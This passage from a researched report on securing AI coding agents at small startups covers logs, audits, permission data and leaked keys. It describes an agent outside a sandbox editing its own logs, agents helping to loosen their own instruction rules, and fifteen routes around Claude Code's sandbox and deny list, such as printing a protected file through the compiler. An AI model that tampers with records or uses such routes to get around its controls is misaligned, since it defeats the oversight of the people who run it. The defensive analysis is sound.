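The company should replace long-lived keys on a schedule. If a thief copies a key at a random moment and nobody notices, replacing it every 90 days leaves the thief an average of 45 days to use it. For a key that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes. A schedule does little against a thief who copies the customer database on the first day, so the company should also replace a key immediately after events such as the loss of a laptop, the departure of an employee who knew the key, or the key's appearance in an agent's session record. To replace a key, the company should first create the new one and check that it works, then cancel the old one and try it to confirm that the provider refuses it, a step that Cline skipped.

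An agent outside a sandbox can edit or delete the session records that Claude Code keeps on the laptop, so the company should copy its logs to a separate account, using a key that can add entries but can't change or remove them. OpenAI, a much larger company, sends logs to central systems, including users' prompts, approval decisions, tool call results and blocked network requests. Logs like these can contain keys and customer data, so few people should be able to read them.

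Another way to expose tampering is a hash chain. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, includes one in his software for managing agents' settings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Each log entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a hash-chained log, if someone alters an old entry, its hash and every later hash no longer match. But an agent that can rewrite the whole file could recompute the chain, so the company still has to store the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write. For a six-person company, keeping the log in a separate account is simpler.

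Somebody also has to notice problems in the log. Bastion's *How to Build a Secure AI Agent*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, suggests alerts when a session costs more than $10 or an agent's tool calls fail more than five times in a row. Bastion gives no evidence for these numbers, and a coding agent may well exceed both on an ordinary day. The guide's alert for any attempt to use a tool the agent isn't permitted to use needs no tuning and would suit a small firm better.

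Every few months, the owner can do the practice restore that Railway recommends, check that yesterday's invoices are there, and write down how long the restore took. Crane learned how old his newest usable backup was only after PocketOS had lost its database.

### Customers, auditors and insurers

Founders keep up a routine like this more reliably when someone outside the company asks about it. Before buying, a business customer may send a security questionnaire asking who can reach its data and which other companies process it. Zhao says customers reviewing Pylon nearly always ask about prompt injection, but Pylon sells support agents, so other startups may be asked about it less often. The startup fills in the answers itself and many customers never verify them, but it can still lose the contract after an incident if an answer was false.

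Larger customers often want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

The company describes its own controls, and the auditor looks for evidence that it followed them. If the company says a second person reviews every code change, the auditor checks a sample of changes for approvals. If it says a founder reviews access every quarter, the auditor asks for the records. An agent's account can fall under the same controls as an employee's.

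According to Bastion, SOC 2 and the international security standard ISO 27001 both apply to agents, but neither explicitly addresses them yet. Bastion advises startups to fit agents into the existing requirements, for example by treating limits on an agent's tools as access control and records of its actions as monitoring. It also says that auditors increasingly ask about AI, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells help with audits.

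This leaves a large gap. An auditor checking access reviews would not normally test the support agent by sending it a malicious email. The auditor also might not notice that an agent has U, S and E together, because each permission may have its own valid approval, and may overlook the personal settings files on engineers' laptops entirely.

The invoicing company could narrow the gap by making the separation rule one of its stated controls and recording a review of every new connector. The auditor could then sample those records. But the company can fail any control it adds, so a founder who mainly wants a clean report has a reason to commit to fewer controls.

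Insurers can apply similar pressure. They commonly ask applicants for cyber insurance about backups and login security, and may dispute a claim if the answers were wrong. It is less clear how often they ask what an applicant's AI agents can access.

A company's own incidents may do more than any questionnaire. LiteLLM and Cline both tightened their handling of keys after failures of their own.

### What users approve

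It is unclear whether anyone has run a representative survey of early-stage firms about these rules. Gergely's newsletter survey reports on small startups separately, but its published result for them is about which tools people use. Surveys of large companies can't show what startups do, because large companies have security teams and manage laptops centrally. The best available evidence comes from one vendor's usage data and from files that developers have published, sometimes by accident.

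Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because the decision seems worth making, but rejecting a plan is also the natural way to ask for changes, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of carelessness, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

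According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow every shell command and that another 43 per cent have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of those with a rule, about 24 per cent of active users would have such broad permission.

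Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to emphasise the failings of manual approval. It doesn't break them down by company size. They also predate the change, so fewer sessions may start in bypass mode now.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom. Their trust may be justified, since they have seen it work, but they have probably not seen it under attack.

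### The permissions people leave in place

UpGuard (2026), a company that sells security software, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. These were the personal files in which Claude Code saves approvals. The table lists some of the commands that the files allow Claude Code to run without asking for approval.

| Command allowed with any options | Share of files | What the agent can do |
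|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and run other commands on the results |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Upload code to a remote repository |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python script |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

Only 1.1 per cent of the personal settings files UpGuard collected forbid any actions. The share of teams that forbid actions is probably higher, because a team can put such rules in a shared settings file, which UpGuard did not collect. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep personal settings out of public repositories. Those who publish them may be less careful than most, or may be working on hobby projects with little to protect.

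UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates the study's findings. The study counted files rather than developers, and the figures near one in five are for particular commands, such as deleting files or pushing code. Permission to delete files without asking is risky, but it is much narrower than unrestricted access to a workstation.

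Saved approvals can also leak keys. When a user chooses "allow always", Claude Code may save the exact command, including any key typed into it, in a settings file. Developers can accidentally include this file when they publish a package on npm. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, by Lakera, another security vendor, describes a scan of about 46,500 npm packages, of which 428 contained the file. Thirty-three of these files, across 30 packages, contained credentials, including GitHub tokens, npm tokens and a plain-text npm username and password.

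Lakera found credentials in about one settings file in thirteen, but in only one npm package in 1,550. It doesn't report whether the credentials still worked, and its count covers packages, so it gives no leak rate for AI startups. A developer can prevent such a leak by adding one line to the list of files that npm leaves out of a package. After a leak, the company has to replace the key, because other people may have copies of the package even if it is withdrawn.

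### Written rules in public projects

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md show which rules people write down and whether they revise them. Zarzycki examined 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars each. About a quarter had such instructions, and 81.8 per cent of those projects had changed them at least once. By contrast, Madatha's study of 10,008 public repositories found that 58 per cent of agent files had only one commit. The results probably differ because Zarzycki chose popular, recently active projects, whose maintainers have more reason to revise their files, and looked several months later. A new startup's repository may resemble either group.

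Instruction files can be edited without a security review. Zarzycki found that 74 per cent of the instructions give no reason, and that only 10.8 per cent of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions. If a rule has no stated reason, its next owner can't tell whether it is still needed. Almost a quarter of the commits that changed these files carry an AI tool's mark, so agents appear to help write their own instructions. A founder should review those changes, particularly any that loosen a rule.

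*Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 of these files and found security content in only 14.8 per cent, according to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in setting. A model picked out 870 apparent security rules from her sample of 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Two security practitioners independently checked 180 passages, some with security rules and some without.

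By the strictest standard, 4.4 per cent of the security rules had a matching setting (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7 per cent). Under looser standards, the share was as high as about 16 per cent. Claude Code can block a particular command, so "do not run rails credentials" has a matching setting. "Never commit secrets or tokens" doesn't, because Claude Code has no built-in setting that checks commits for secrets, and a team would need a separate scanner. A rule's wording didn't reliably show whether it had a matching setting.

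The 4.4 per cent figure makes the situation look worse than it has to be. Yan did not count a setting as a match for a rule if it would also block many safe actions. The rule "run npm publish only when cutting a release" therefore has no match, because Claude Code can't tell whether a release is under way, but a founder could forbid the agent to publish at all and publish releases manually. Yan also didn't check whether teams enforced their rules by other means, such as automated tests.

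At the monthly check, the owner could write beside each security rule the setting that enforces it, or mark the rule as advice if no setting does. Madatha found permission limits in under 1 per cent of agent files, compared with 33 per cent of the files that configure GitHub's automated jobs. He calls this result indicative because it relies on a fragile program and 31 confirmed cases. He also works for an IT services company and proposes his own software as the remedy.

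### One researcher's deny list

Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models that he doesn't want to send to an AI company. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the agent must not. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes his attempt to enforce this with a container, permission rules and Claude Code's sandbox.

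None of the three can make the distinction, because the agent starts the compiler and both run under the same user account. Roy listed fifteen ways the agent could get the contents of a protected file. In his setup, the permission rules and the sandbox both cover two of them, the sandbox alone covers seven, the permission rules alone cover one, and neither covers the other five. For example, the agent could use the compiler to print the file instead of compiling it.

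The agent could also get an earlier version of the file from git. A startup has the same problem when someone deletes a key from its code. The key remains in the project's history, so the company also has to replace the key.

Roy judged the fifteen routes himself, mostly by reasoning from the product's documentation. He tried only two of them, on decoy files, and Claude Code refused both. His results therefore show what each protection is designed to cover in one setup, not how often an attack would succeed.

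Roy's list of forbidden commands shows how the rules themselves can drift. Over five weeks, four revisions took it from 14 rules to 586. The first three added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none but fixed a mistake. The list had blocked 15 commands from reading a protected folder but not from reading a separate protected file. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of what he wants to protect, so the entries for the folder and the file can't diverge. A startup with several agents could generate its settings from its list in the same way.

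Roy also counted 64 commands that Claude Code refused during seven weeks of ordinary work. Of these, 28 crossed limits on where the agent could work, 26 involved destructive commands such as deletion, and five were deliberate tests. Only four counted as attempts to reach a protected file, though his sorting method puts that category last and may undercount it. In 54 of the 64 cases, Claude Code refused a whole chain of commands from the agent when only one broke a rule. Such interruptions tempt people to loosen their rules.

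The record omits refusals by the agent's built-in file tools, and Roy doesn't say how many commands went through, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from it. It also covers only one person using one product, on a project where the protected files rarely came up. Roy expects a project whose protected files change every day to produce a very different record.
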